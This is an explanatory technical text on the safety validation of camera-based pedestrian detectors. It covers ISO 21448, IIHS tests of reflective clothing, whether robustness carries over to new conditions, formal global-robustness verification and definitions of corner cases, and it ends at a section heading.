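Car makers have a standard for such conditions, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". A car can cause harm even when no part is broken, for example because its software fails to perceive its surroundings correctly (ISO, 2022). A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics and software.

In ISO 21448, hazardous behaviour needs both a weakness in the system and a *triggering condition* that exposes it. The weakness can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. In one of the standard's examples, emergency braking activates on a highway because the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The weakness is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever in the situation led to the mistake. ISO notes that either kind of weakness may be known or unknown at a given point in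 the system's life.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | A person stands in dense fog, and tests show that the car doesn't brake |
| Unknown | A person wears a costume that nobody considered, and the car would brake anyway | Something that nobody considered would make the car fail to brake |

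The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) calls the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3. Testing should shrink both areas. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system, describes how. Developers first verify that the system meets its requirements in the known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones, which become known once found.

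After developers find an unsafe scenario, they still have to improve the system or restrict its use before they can move the scenario to the known and harmless area. The search continues after the car goes on sale, because the standard also requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in the field, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but the risk also depends on how likely they are and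 how much harm they do.

Suppose one detector fails in a single scenario that occurs once every 10,000 km, and another fails in 1,000 different scenarios that each occur once every 10 million km. Both fail once every 10,000 km on average. After 100,000 km of test driving, the engineers will almost certainly have seen the first detector's only problem, and fixing it removes all the risk. They will have seen only about ten of the second detector's 1,000 problems, so fixing those removes about 1% of the risk.

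Removing failures one by one works well when a few common conditions cause most of them, but it hardly works when thousands of rare conditions do. The standard therefore relies on statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Ryan and McDermid warn that retraining can substantially change where a model works, so a scenario that was safe with the old version may be hazardous with the new one.

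### Reflective clothing

Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, depend more directly on what the sensors and software can recognise. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed the road in the dark.

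The mannequin wore one of four outfits: all black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or all white. The strips followed a "biological motion" layout, which makes a walking person's movement stand out in headlights. The crosswalk was either unlit (0 lux) or lit by light towers to an average of 10 or 20 lux. The cars used low beams in all twelve combinations of clothing and lighting, and were also tested using high beams with the black outfit on the unlit road.

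The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. Neither slowed down when the mannequin wore the reflective strips. The Forester stopped in time in all but one run, a collision rate of 2%.

The strips should make a person easier to see, but they made the outcome worse for both the CR-V and the CX-5. Under street lighting of 10 and 20 lux, the CR-V slowed somewhat for the mannequin in black or white but not for the one with strips. Its result on the unlit road does not show that the strips caused the problem, because with low beams it didn't slow for the black outfit either. The CX-5 cut its speed by 30% for the black outfit without street lighting, and by more with it, but didn't slow for the strips in either case.

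Reflective strips on clothing make pedestrians easier for people to see, but in this case they made pedestrians harder for the model to detect. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that the conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are also the hard ones for a model. Engineers who list test conditions by asking what would make a pedestrian hard to see would probably leave out reflective strips.

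The existing ratings did not reveal the weakness. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, the institute's standard mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. In its earlier night-time tests, the Forester earned the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". The institute had not evaluated the CX-5. The CR-V's rating fairly summarized its performance in that test but was a poor guide to how it would respond to a road worker in high-visibility clothing.

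The hit rates don't show how often these systems would fail on real roads, because they depend on the mix of outfits and lighting that the researchers chose, and most pedestrians don't wear reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey also can't tell whether the sensors or the software caused the failures. They suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms may be "too brittle" to cope with variations in how pedestrians look at night. The Forester's result at least shows that a car on sale in 2023 could handle these conditions.

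The researchers named reflective clothing before they tested it, so it was not really an unknown unknown. But they chose it independently of the car makers and of their own institute's standard test, and that was enough to find a serious failure in two of three cars.

### Whether robustness carries over to new conditions

An incomplete list would matter less if a detector that copes with the listed conditions also tended to cope with the others. Researchers can study this by training a network on one kind of disturbance and testing it on another that they know about but the network has not seen.

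Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and three standard networks recognised 16 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and bottles, in photographs altered in one of twelve ways. Although the people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, they did about as well as the networks when the colours changed and better with all the other alterations, by a wide margin for blur, rotation and noise. One network answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise.

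The researchers then trained new networks on altered images, using one kind of alteration, two kinds, or all but one. The networks beat people on the exact alterations they had trained on but did very badly on others. The clearest case involves two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, which is about 6% accuracy with 16 categories.

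People's performance suggests that broad robustness is possible, since nobody grows up seeing most of these alterations. But these networks classified single objects and learned from about a fifth of the usual ImageNet training images, which may have made them more fragile than a detector with more varied training.

A later study, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021), helps to explain when robustness carries over. Several new forms of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of images to the training set, had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C. Mintun represented each alteration as a point in a space where similar alterations lie close together, then measured the distance from each test corruption to the nearest alteration used in training. Networks tended to perform better when this distance was shorter.

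Mintun then tested the networks on new corruptions, chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and their robustness fell significantly. ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its 15 corruptions, but developers can still train on alterations that happen to resemble them. A high score may therefore mean that the training covered similar effects, which is useful to know but is little evidence of robustness to dissimilar ones.

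Researchers have found the same pattern with disturbances that an attacker designs to make a network fail. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Daniel Kang and others created attacks that resemble fog, snow and image compression. Training against one or several kinds of attack did not make networks robust to the kinds left out. In 2023, Max Kaufmann and others extended this work with eighteen new attacks and identified training methods that improved robustness to unforeseen ones. These attacks are a harsher test than real weather, but the results show that how well robustness carries over to new kinds of disturbance depends on the training method.

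Augmentation is still widely used. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruption. The same paper finds that the internal features that stay stable under noise and fog become scarcer in a network's deeper layers, which represent more abstract properties of the image. Researchers also still use the networks from 2018. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares their errors with those of people, and includes networks trained on one alteration and then tested on all the others.

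Current detectors learn from far more varied images, so the chance-level result of 2018 doesn't predict how they would perform in uniform noise. But it does mean that a manufacturer can't assume success in fog will carry over to snow. To support that claim, the manufacturer could keep snow out of the training data, test the detector in snow, and report how much its performance dropped. Even then, the result would apply only to snow and perhaps to similar conditions, and no one can measure how similar snow is to a condition that nobody has named.

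## Robustness proved for every input, and what the proof leaves out

A test covers only the inputs someone chose, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including images nobody has thought of. However, someone must first define the region and the property to be proved in mathematical symbols, and no useful network can satisfy the most obvious property.

### Local and global robustness in symbols

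Let f be the network and X the region the proof covers. For inputs x and y, |x − y| is the largest difference in any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, |x − y| ≤ 2/255 means no pixel value differs by more than two brightness levels.

The network is *locally robust* at an input x₀, with tolerance ε, if:

for every x in X: if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x₀)

For a chosen output f(x), such as the confidence score for a pedestrian, it is *(ε, δ)-globally robust* if:

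for every x and y in X: if |x − y| ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ

Some papers swap the two letters.

A tester can refute local robustness at x₀ with one run of the network, on a nearby input that gets a different label, but refuting global robustness takes two runs. If a detector gives one image a score of 0.70 and a nearly identical image a score of 0.50, neither score is wrong by itself, and the drop shows only when the two are compared. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore class global robustness as a *2-safety* property, one that concerns two runs of the same program. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, has to reason about both runs together, which takes much more computation than proving a property of a single run.

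### Why some label must change

The natural way to extend local robustness to the whole region is to require that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. The example of the street scene that fades into an empty one shows that a pedestrian detector can't meet this requirement. For the same reason, neither can any classifier that gives at least two labels on a connected region (one without gaps).

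Take an input a with the label "pedestrian" and an input b with the label "no pedestrian". Suppose that X contains the straight line between them, as it does when X is the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Choose a whole number n that is at least |a − b|/ε, and mark n + 1 evenly spaced points on the line:

xₖ = a + (k/n)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, n

Neighbouring points are |a − b|/n apart, which is at most ε. The walk starts at a point labelled "pedestrian" and ends at one without that label. The first point without the label and the point just before it are within ε of each other but have different labels, so the classifier breaks the requirement.

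If the straight line from a to b leaves X, a chain of short steps inside X still joins the two points. Any input within ε of a reachable input is also reachable, so the chains could fail to reach b only if X had a gap.

With ε = 2/255, the walk takes at most 128 steps. A tester can find two adjacent images with different labels in at most seven runs of the detector, by testing the midpoint of the line, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. Most points on the line are blends of two images that no camera would produce, but restricting X to real images may not help. Images of a person walking away into fog also form a chain in which each image is nearly identical to the next, yet the person is visible at one end and not at the other.

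### Properties that a network can satisfy

The (ε, δ) definition avoids the problem by letting the output change a little. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, trace the definition to the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verification tool. A label can still change under this definition, for example when the score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5. But a label is safe if its score is far enough from the threshold. If δ is 0.05, any image with a score of at least 0.55 keeps the label "pedestrian". With several classes, the leading score can fall by δ while another rises by δ, so a label is safe if its lead is more than 2δ.

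Another option is a definition that lets the classifier abstain, such as the one Klas Leino and others proposed in 2021. Two nearby inputs may get different answers only if one answer is "don't know". The walk from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" then has to cross a strip of "don't know" that is wider than one step of ε. A detector that always abstains satisfies this definition, so an evaluator also needs to know how often the detector abstains on real roads.

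In *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) define confidence as the gap between the top score and the next highest. Their tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest confidence that guarantees no permitted change to an input can alter its label. It does this by tightening a lower and an upper bound on that threshold. If it finds an input with a confidence of 5 whose label it can change, the threshold must be above 5. If it proves that no permitted change alters any label with a confidence of 8 or more, the threshold is at most 8. Engineers can stop the search at any time and use the upper bound.

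Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen looked for the smallest lead at which blacking out a 3 by 3 square in the middle of a handwritten "2" could never change its label to "3". Their tool, VHAGaR, found the exact value within three hours. Sampling gave a value about a third as large, so an engineer relying on it would have trusted labels that the black square could still change. VHAGaR also handles shifts, rotations and changes in brightness or contrast, which can alter pixel values far more than sensor noise does.

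Athavale and colleagues use confidences that add up to 1 across the classes, and compare two conditions with a confidence threshold τ:

asymmetric: if |x − y| ≤ ε and confidence(x) > τ, then label(x) = label(y)

symmetric: if |x − y| ≤ ε and both confidences are above τ, then label(x) = label(y)

In their example, the network labels a picture of a dog "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a small change to the picture, "cat" with 60%. If τ is 80%, the asymmetric condition forbids this and the symmetric one allows it.

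A detector that reduces each image to one number z illustrates the difference. Suppose its confidence in "pedestrian" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the label changes at z = 0. It is more than 75% confident of a pedestrian when z is above about 1.10, and more than 75% confident of no pedestrian when z is below about −1.10. These zones are about 2.20 apart, so a change that moves z by up to 1.5 cannot take an image from one to the other, and the symmetric condition holds at τ = 0.75. The asymmetric condition fails because the same change can move z from 1.1 to −0.4, which turns a confident "pedestrian" into "no pedestrian" with 60% confidence.

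Athavale and colleagues defend the symmetric condition because a system can reject low-confidence answers or refer them to a person. That is reasonable for sorting photographs, but nobody can check an image in the second before a car has to brake. If the car treats a low-confidence "no pedestrian" as a reason not to brake, the symmetric condition allows the error that matters most. In that case, an evaluator should ask for the asymmetric condition.

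### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of these tools work on networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Athavale and colleagues use a tiny example with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative here, so the sum unit simply outputs it. The difference unit outputs x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger than x₂, and zero otherwise. The total is therefore 2x₁ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other, which a single formula covers:

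f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂)

Suppose each input changes by at most 0.1. Then x₁ changes by at most 0.1, and so does the larger of the two inputs, so the output changes by at most 0.2. The network is therefore (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust on the square. The bound can't be smaller, because going from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2) raises the output from 1.0 to 1.2.

This proof covers infinitely many pairs of inputs in a few lines, but it depends on a short formula for the whole network. A network with hundreds of units has no such formula, so a tool has to work through the network unit by unit.

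### How the tools find a proof

Solver-based tools such as Reluplex rely on every ReLU unit being either on or off. Once the tool has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and finding the largest possible change in its output is a routine calculation. The tool joins two copies of the network, requires their inputs to lie within ε of each other, and searches the on/off combinations. In the small example, the difference unit can be on or off in each copy, which gives four cases, and the largest change is 0.2 in every case.

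Two copies of a network with 64 units have 2^128 combinations of on-off choices. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but running time still rises steeply with the number of units. Wang and colleagues timed Reluplex on networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars. It took 2 seconds with 8 hidden units, 130 seconds with 12 and 8 hours with 16, and it did not finish within a day with 32. A mixed-integer solver, which represents each on-off choice as a 0 or 1, took 74 seconds with 32 units but did not finish within a day with 64.

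Faster tools replace each uncertain ReLU with a strip that contains it, which gives a bound that is safe but too large. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 0.5, so the output of the small network is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5. This puts the output between 0 and 2.5, although its true range is 0 to 2.

The unknown amounts can make the bound too large when the tool compares two runs. If the tool follows each copy separately, each copy has its own unknown amount. The inputs can then account for a change of 0.2 and the unknown amounts for another 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.7, more than three times the true value.

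Wang and colleagues reduce this error by tracking the difference between the copies at every unit, a method they call *interleaving twin-network encoding*. If the input to a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by between 0 and d. In the example, the input to the difference unit can change by at most 0.2 in either direction, so the change in its output is always within 0.1 of d/2. Using this limit lowers the bound on the whole network from 0.7 to 0.3.

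Splitting the problem by the sign of d can remove the remaining error. If d is positive, the output of the difference unit rises by at most d, and the total change is at most 0.2. The same holds if d is negative. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their tool on this kind of split in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. At each step, the tool chooses the unit where a split should tighten the bound most.

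TwoSafe, the tool by Athavale and colleagues, uses *zonotopes*. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and several sliders, each of which can move between −1 and 1. The tool works in four steps:

1. It describes every permitted pair of inputs. For an input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, it writes x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c. The shared slider a places the pair, while b and c move the two values up to 0.1 apart.
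2. It passes three zonotopes through the network layer by layer, one for each run and one for the difference between them. Weighted sums are exact, and each ReLU that could be on or off adds a slider for the error.
3. At the output, it checks for every two different labels whether one run could give one label and the other run the other, with the required confidence. A confidence of 90% requires a lead of at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, over every other score.
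4. If no such disagreement is possible, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool runs the suspected pair through the actual network. A real disagreement refutes the property. After a false alarm, the tool halves the range of one slider and tries again on each half, until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

The main new idea is how the pairs are described. Simpler descriptions fail. If x and y share all their sliders, they are always equal, so the tool would prove nothing about changed inputs. If y has one extra slider of size 0.1, y can range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the tool may report failures outside the region.

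### How large the networks can be

In 2024, some of the same researchers published a tool that handled confidence-based robustness for networks of up to 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on much larger networks, with a limit of two hours per proof. The table shows some of their results.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
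| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 s |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
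| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7 s |

The 2024 tool ran out of memory on every activity-recognition problem, and on the particle and aircraft networks it either timed out or reported failures that were not real.

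The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The activity network, which infers from sensor data whether a person is walking or standing, is the largest of the three but the fastest to verify. Its developers had trained it with a technique known to make other verification problems easier. The aircraft network has fewer units but six layers, and its hardest proof needed 168,798 splits.

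The aircraft result also covers only a region X that confines three of the five inputs to narrow intervals. Although TwoSafe found at least one input with the required confidence for each of the other networks, it found none for this one. If the region contains no such input, the property holds trivially and the proof gives no information about how the network behaves.

The increase from 15 units to 500 applies to confidence-based properties. For the (ε, δ) property, Wang and colleagues had already obtained a bound in 2022 for a digit classifier with 5,824 hidden units, in three and a half hours. They proved that a change of two brightness levels changes one of the classifier's scores by at most 1.521, while the largest change they found by searching was 0.519. The true maximum lies between the two, so the bound may be almost three times too high.

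"Global" can also mean different things in different results. In Fukuda and colleagues' experiments on images, X is a small box around a single picture, so the proof covers only pairs of inputs within that box. Even with this restriction, their tool and the earlier one it builds on together solved only 42 of 117 problems for a traffic-sign network with 6,287 units, with time limits of half an hour to two hours per problem.

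A full-size camera image has about 11,000 times as many values as the activity network has inputs. None of these results comes close to a global proof for a pedestrian detector at that resolution.

### A guarantee from random samples

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) offer a weaker guarantee that works for networks of any size. They draw random inputs and, for each one, record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. An input is a counterexample if the confidence is at least τ and the distance is less than ε.

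If a large enough sample contains no counterexample, then counterexamples probably make up less than a share p of all inputs. Let q be the accepted risk that an unlucky sample makes this conclusion wrong. A sample of s inputs is large enough if

s ≥ (2 / (p ln 2)) × (ln(1/q) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sp/8)))

Because s appears on both sides, a computer finds the smallest value that works. With p and q both at 1%, the smallest s is about 6,800 inputs. Lowering p to 0.1% raises that value to about 83,000.

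The formula doesn't include the number of pixels or units, because the method reduces every input to two numbers, a distance and a confidence. On a graph of the two, the counterexamples for any choice of ε and τ fill one corner. Such corners can pick out every subset of some pairs of points, but not of any set of three. This limit of two, the *VC dimension*, is the 2 in front of ln(2s). The guarantee holds for all choices of ε and τ at once, so an evaluator can look at the sample before choosing which combination to report.

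The guarantee assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the system will encounter. Successive video frames are not independent, so 6,800 frames from one drive would not satisfy this assumption.

The method must also measure the distance to the nearest input with a different label. An exact verifier can do this but is slow. An attack, which searches for a small change that alters the label, is fast but can miss the nearest such input. It then overestimates the distance, and a guarantee based on it may be too strong.

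A bound on the share of counterexamples among all inputs can be misleading if few inputs reach the confidence threshold. If only 2% do, counterexamples that make up 1% of all inputs could be half of the confident ones. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to bound the share of confident inputs, and divide the first bound by the second. Even 1% of confident inputs may be too many for a car. At 30 images a second, a small change could alter the label of up to 18 images a minute. This is not a failure rate, because such changes may never occur.

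### What the proofs leave out

A detector that never reports anyone satisfies all these properties, so engineers also need evidence that a system's answers are right to show that it is safe. Wang and colleagues provide this for a simulated cruise control, in which a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a 24-by-48-pixel colour image.

They calculated that the controller stays safe if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14, in the simulation's units. They proved that changing every pixel value by up to two levels moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's largest error on their collection of unaltered images was 0.0730. The two figures add up to 0.1298, which is below 0.14, so they concluded that the system was safe.

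The proved part of this argument is sound for the stated region, but the 0.0730 error was measured on the collection of images, not proved. An image outside the collection could produce a larger error, and the margin is small, since any error above 0.0832 would invalidate the argument. The conclusion that the car is safe therefore depends on how well the collection represents the images the car will encounter.

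Their simulations also show what happens when changes exceed ε. In more than 1,000 minutes of driving with deliberately harmful changes of up to two levels, the error never passed 0.14. With changes of up to five levels, it sometimes did, but the car stayed safe. With ten levels, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

An (ε, δ) proof also limits the effect of larger changes, but the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. If a change of two levels can move a pedestrian score by at most 0.05, a change of twenty levels can move it by at most 0.5, because it amounts to ten steps of two levels. Ordinary events on the road change pixels by far more than twenty levels. When the image of a person in a dark coat shifts by one pixel against a white wall, the values along the edge can change by more than 100 levels.

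Confidence-based proofs also exclude inputs the network is unsure about. For a pedestrian detector, these may include a distant person at night or someone half hidden by a parked van, the cases an evaluator most wants to know about. Raising τ makes a proof easier partly because it excludes more of these cases. An evaluator who sees a proof for τ = 0.99 also needs to know what share of real road images reach that confidence and how often the detector is confidently wrong.

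The proof also covers a slightly different network from the one running in the car. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a correct proof about the exact network does not necessarily hold for the deployed network.

Their simplest example is the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1. In double precision, a common 64-bit number format, the processor can't store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it down to 2^53, so it gets 0 if it works from left to right. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Processors that run many operations in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

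These examples use extreme numbers, and in an ordinary network the differences are usually small. They matter when a proof leaves little margin, for example when it shows that a score never falls below 0.5 and the threshold is exactly 0.5. Szász and colleagues point out that running the verifier with greater precision doesn't help, because the proof still describes the exact network. They suggest that fixed-point arithmetic might solve this, since engineers can bound its rounding error. If engineers round the weights to fit the car's processor, the proof has to be about the rounded network.

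### Where such proofs are useful

Verifier developers could reply that a pedestrian detector is the wrong test for their tools. Many useful networks are small for practical reasons. Athavale and colleagues point out that CERN's particle classifier has to run on specialised chips within strict time limits, and that wearable devices have little memory or power. If the inputs are a few physical quantities, engineers can also specify the whole input region and set ε to a physically meaningful value, such as the known error of an airspeed sensor.

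When a network has few input variables, a robustness proof can turn a handful of tests into evidence about every possible input. For the two-input network, every point of the square is within 0.1 of one of 25 evenly spaced test points. Since the network is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust, its output at any untested point is within 0.2 of an output the engineers have checked. If they also know how much the correct answer can vary over that distance, they can bound the error everywhere. This approach is infeasible for the activity network, because testing even two values for each of its 561 inputs would take 2^561 tests, a number with 169 digits.

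In a car, this favours proofs about a small network that decides when to brake from a few numbers, such as the distance to a pedestrian and the speeds of both. The camera network that supplies the distance is harder to prove things about. Faster computers and better tools may allow proofs about larger networks, but they will not define which images are real street scenes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that no such formal description generally exists, so their property also covers meaningless noise. The confidence it requires may therefore depend on an image that no camera will ever produce.

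## Corner cases: what counts as one and how they are generated

No tool can yet prove that a full-size camera network finds every pedestrian, so engineers also look for inputs on which it fails. Testing random images of ordinary streets finds failures slowly, because a good detector handles most of these images correctly. Engineers therefore concentrate on *corner cases*, which are rare or difficult inputs on which the system is likely to fail and where a failure matters. Several more exact definitions exist, and they don't always cover the same images.

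### Extreme values in combination

In hardware and software testing, a corner case is a rare combination of parameter values, typically with several at the ends of their ranges. If each parameter is an axis on a graph, the permitted values form a box, and the combinations in which every value is extreme are its corners. The speed and temperature ranges for pedestrian braking in Standard No. 127 form a rectangle with four corners, one of which is the highest speed at the lowest temperature. With ten parameters, the box has 2^10, or 1,024, corners.

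Testers can list these combinations and repeat them exactly. But the definition covers only conditions that someone has made into parameters, and failures don't always occur at the extremes. In Hsu's track tests, one car warned of pedestrians more reliably at night than by day.

### Unpredictable objects that matter

Researchers who work on driving perception usually start from the scene instead. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) proposes that a corner case needs a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable but usually doesn't affect the driving. The same goes for a pedestrian behaving very strangely far from the car's path. Situations that the system can predict don't count either, because the paper assumes that the system will deal with them.

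Engineers can look for corner cases by training a network on ordinary traffic to predict the next video frame, then comparing its prediction with the frame the camera records. A large difference suggests a corner case. This works for a person who runs into the road, but not for one in a dark coat who stands still, because each frame looks much like the one before. The prediction is then accurate even if the detector misses the person in every frame.

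Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, use the same definition and sort corner cases into five levels, from those that should in theory be easiest to detect to those that should be hardest.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Pixel values, in all or part of the image | Glare from a setting sun, a leaf on the windscreen |
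| Domain | The general surroundings | Piles of snow along the street, traffic that drives on the left |
| Object | The kind of object | A bear in the road, a person on crutches |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A fallen tree in the road, a demonstration |
| Scenario | The course of events over several frames | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses a later version of this scheme, which also covers sensors other than cameras. It splits the pixel level into hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, and physical effects, such as dirt on the lens.

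The levels are broader than the definition. Breitenstein and colleagues include overtaking a cyclist, which they class as known, and an open railway crossing that was missing from the training data, which they class as harmless. They intend the examples almost as instructions for people who record test footage. The list suits that purpose, but it is less useful for deciding whether a given image is a corner case. For example, a person on crutches is an ordinary sight in any town, and is an anomaly only compared with footage that contains few such people.

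### High expected loss

Another definition starts from the cost of mistakes. In machine learning, the *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Engineers can multiply it by a weight for how much the case matters to the task, and average the result over the possible correct answers. An image x is then a corner case if even the best available answer has a high expected cost:

min over a of Σ p(y | x) × w(x, y, c) × loss(a, y) > τ

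Here a is an answer the system could give, y is a possible correct answer, and the sum runs over all y. The probability of y for this image is p(y | x). The weight w can depend on the context c, such as the distance to the person. The engineers choose the threshold τ.

Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. The loss is multiplied by 10 if there is a person in the car's path and by 1 if there is nobody. For an image with a 40% chance of showing a person, answering "person" has an expected weighted loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and answering "nobody" has one of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The lower value, 0.6, is above a threshold of 0.3, so the image is a corner case. If the possible person is far from the road and the weight for a person is only 0.5, the expected weighted loss of answering "nobody" falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is below the threshold, so the image is not a corner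 case.

Whether an image counts as a corner case depends heavily on where the probabilities come from. Suppose the image shows a person in a chicken costume whom any human would recognise as a person. If the probabilities are the true ones, the probability of a person is 1. The best answer then has an expected cost of 0, so the image can't be a corner case, however often the detector misses the person. If the probabilities come from the detector, its confident mistakes don't count as corner cases. For example, if the detector gives this person a probability of only 2%, the expected cost is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which is below the threshold.

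On labelled test images, the evaluator can avoid both problems by using the known correct answer and the detector's actual answer. Missing the person then carries a penalty of 10. But this method requires labels, so it can't identify corner cases while the car is driving.

### Three pedestrians

The table shows how the definitions apply to a person crossing the road in a costume, a pedestrian reflected in a shop window, and a child half hidden by a parked car.

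| | Extreme combination | Unpredictable and relevant | High expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costume | Only if clothing is a parameter | Yes, if the system has learned nothing similar | Yes if the detector is unsure, no if it is sure that nobody is there |
| Reflection | Only if glass and viewing angle are parameters | Doubtful, because nobody is at that spot | Depends on the weight for needless braking |
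| Child | Yes, if most of the child is hidden and the car is close | Yes when the child steps out, doubtful while the child stands still | Yes, because few pixels show a person and a miss is very costly |

The reflection is the hardest to classify. A detector that reports a person inside the shop has the location wrong, and braking for that person could cause a rear-end crash. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* similarly lists people on a billboard as a scene-level corner case. But a reflection can also reveal a real person hidden from the camera. Breitenstein and colleagues give a similar example, where the camera sees the shadow of a pedestrian who is still behind a wall. Whether the detector should report such evidence depends on the intended function, which the engineers have to state first.

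The definitions suit different jobs. Engineers can use extreme combinations to plan track tests, the levels to decide what to film, and the loss to rank labelled images after a test. A claim that a detector "handles corner cases" is too vague to check unless the testers state which definition they used.

### Corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. Many corner cases are OOD, but an input can be one without being the other. A hot-air balloon above the street may be unlike anything in the training footage, yet a detector can safely ignore it. The detector may fail to recognize a child between parked cars because only the top of the child's head is visible, even if such scenes appear thousands of times in the footage.

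In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue that collecting example situations does not scale and ignores how a model generalises from its training data. They therefore define corner cases through the training distribution, and report that their method recognises them well on standard benchmarks. They also tested combined cases by adding fog to Lost & Found, a set of images of small obstacles on the road.

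An advantage of their approach is that nobody has to write a list. But they built their benchmarks by extending existing tests for OOD detection, so good results on them don't show whether "corner case" should mean something else. The training distribution also contains no information about the consequences of an error, which engineers would still need to add to distinguish the balloon from a person in a wheelchair.

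### Inputs on which models disagree

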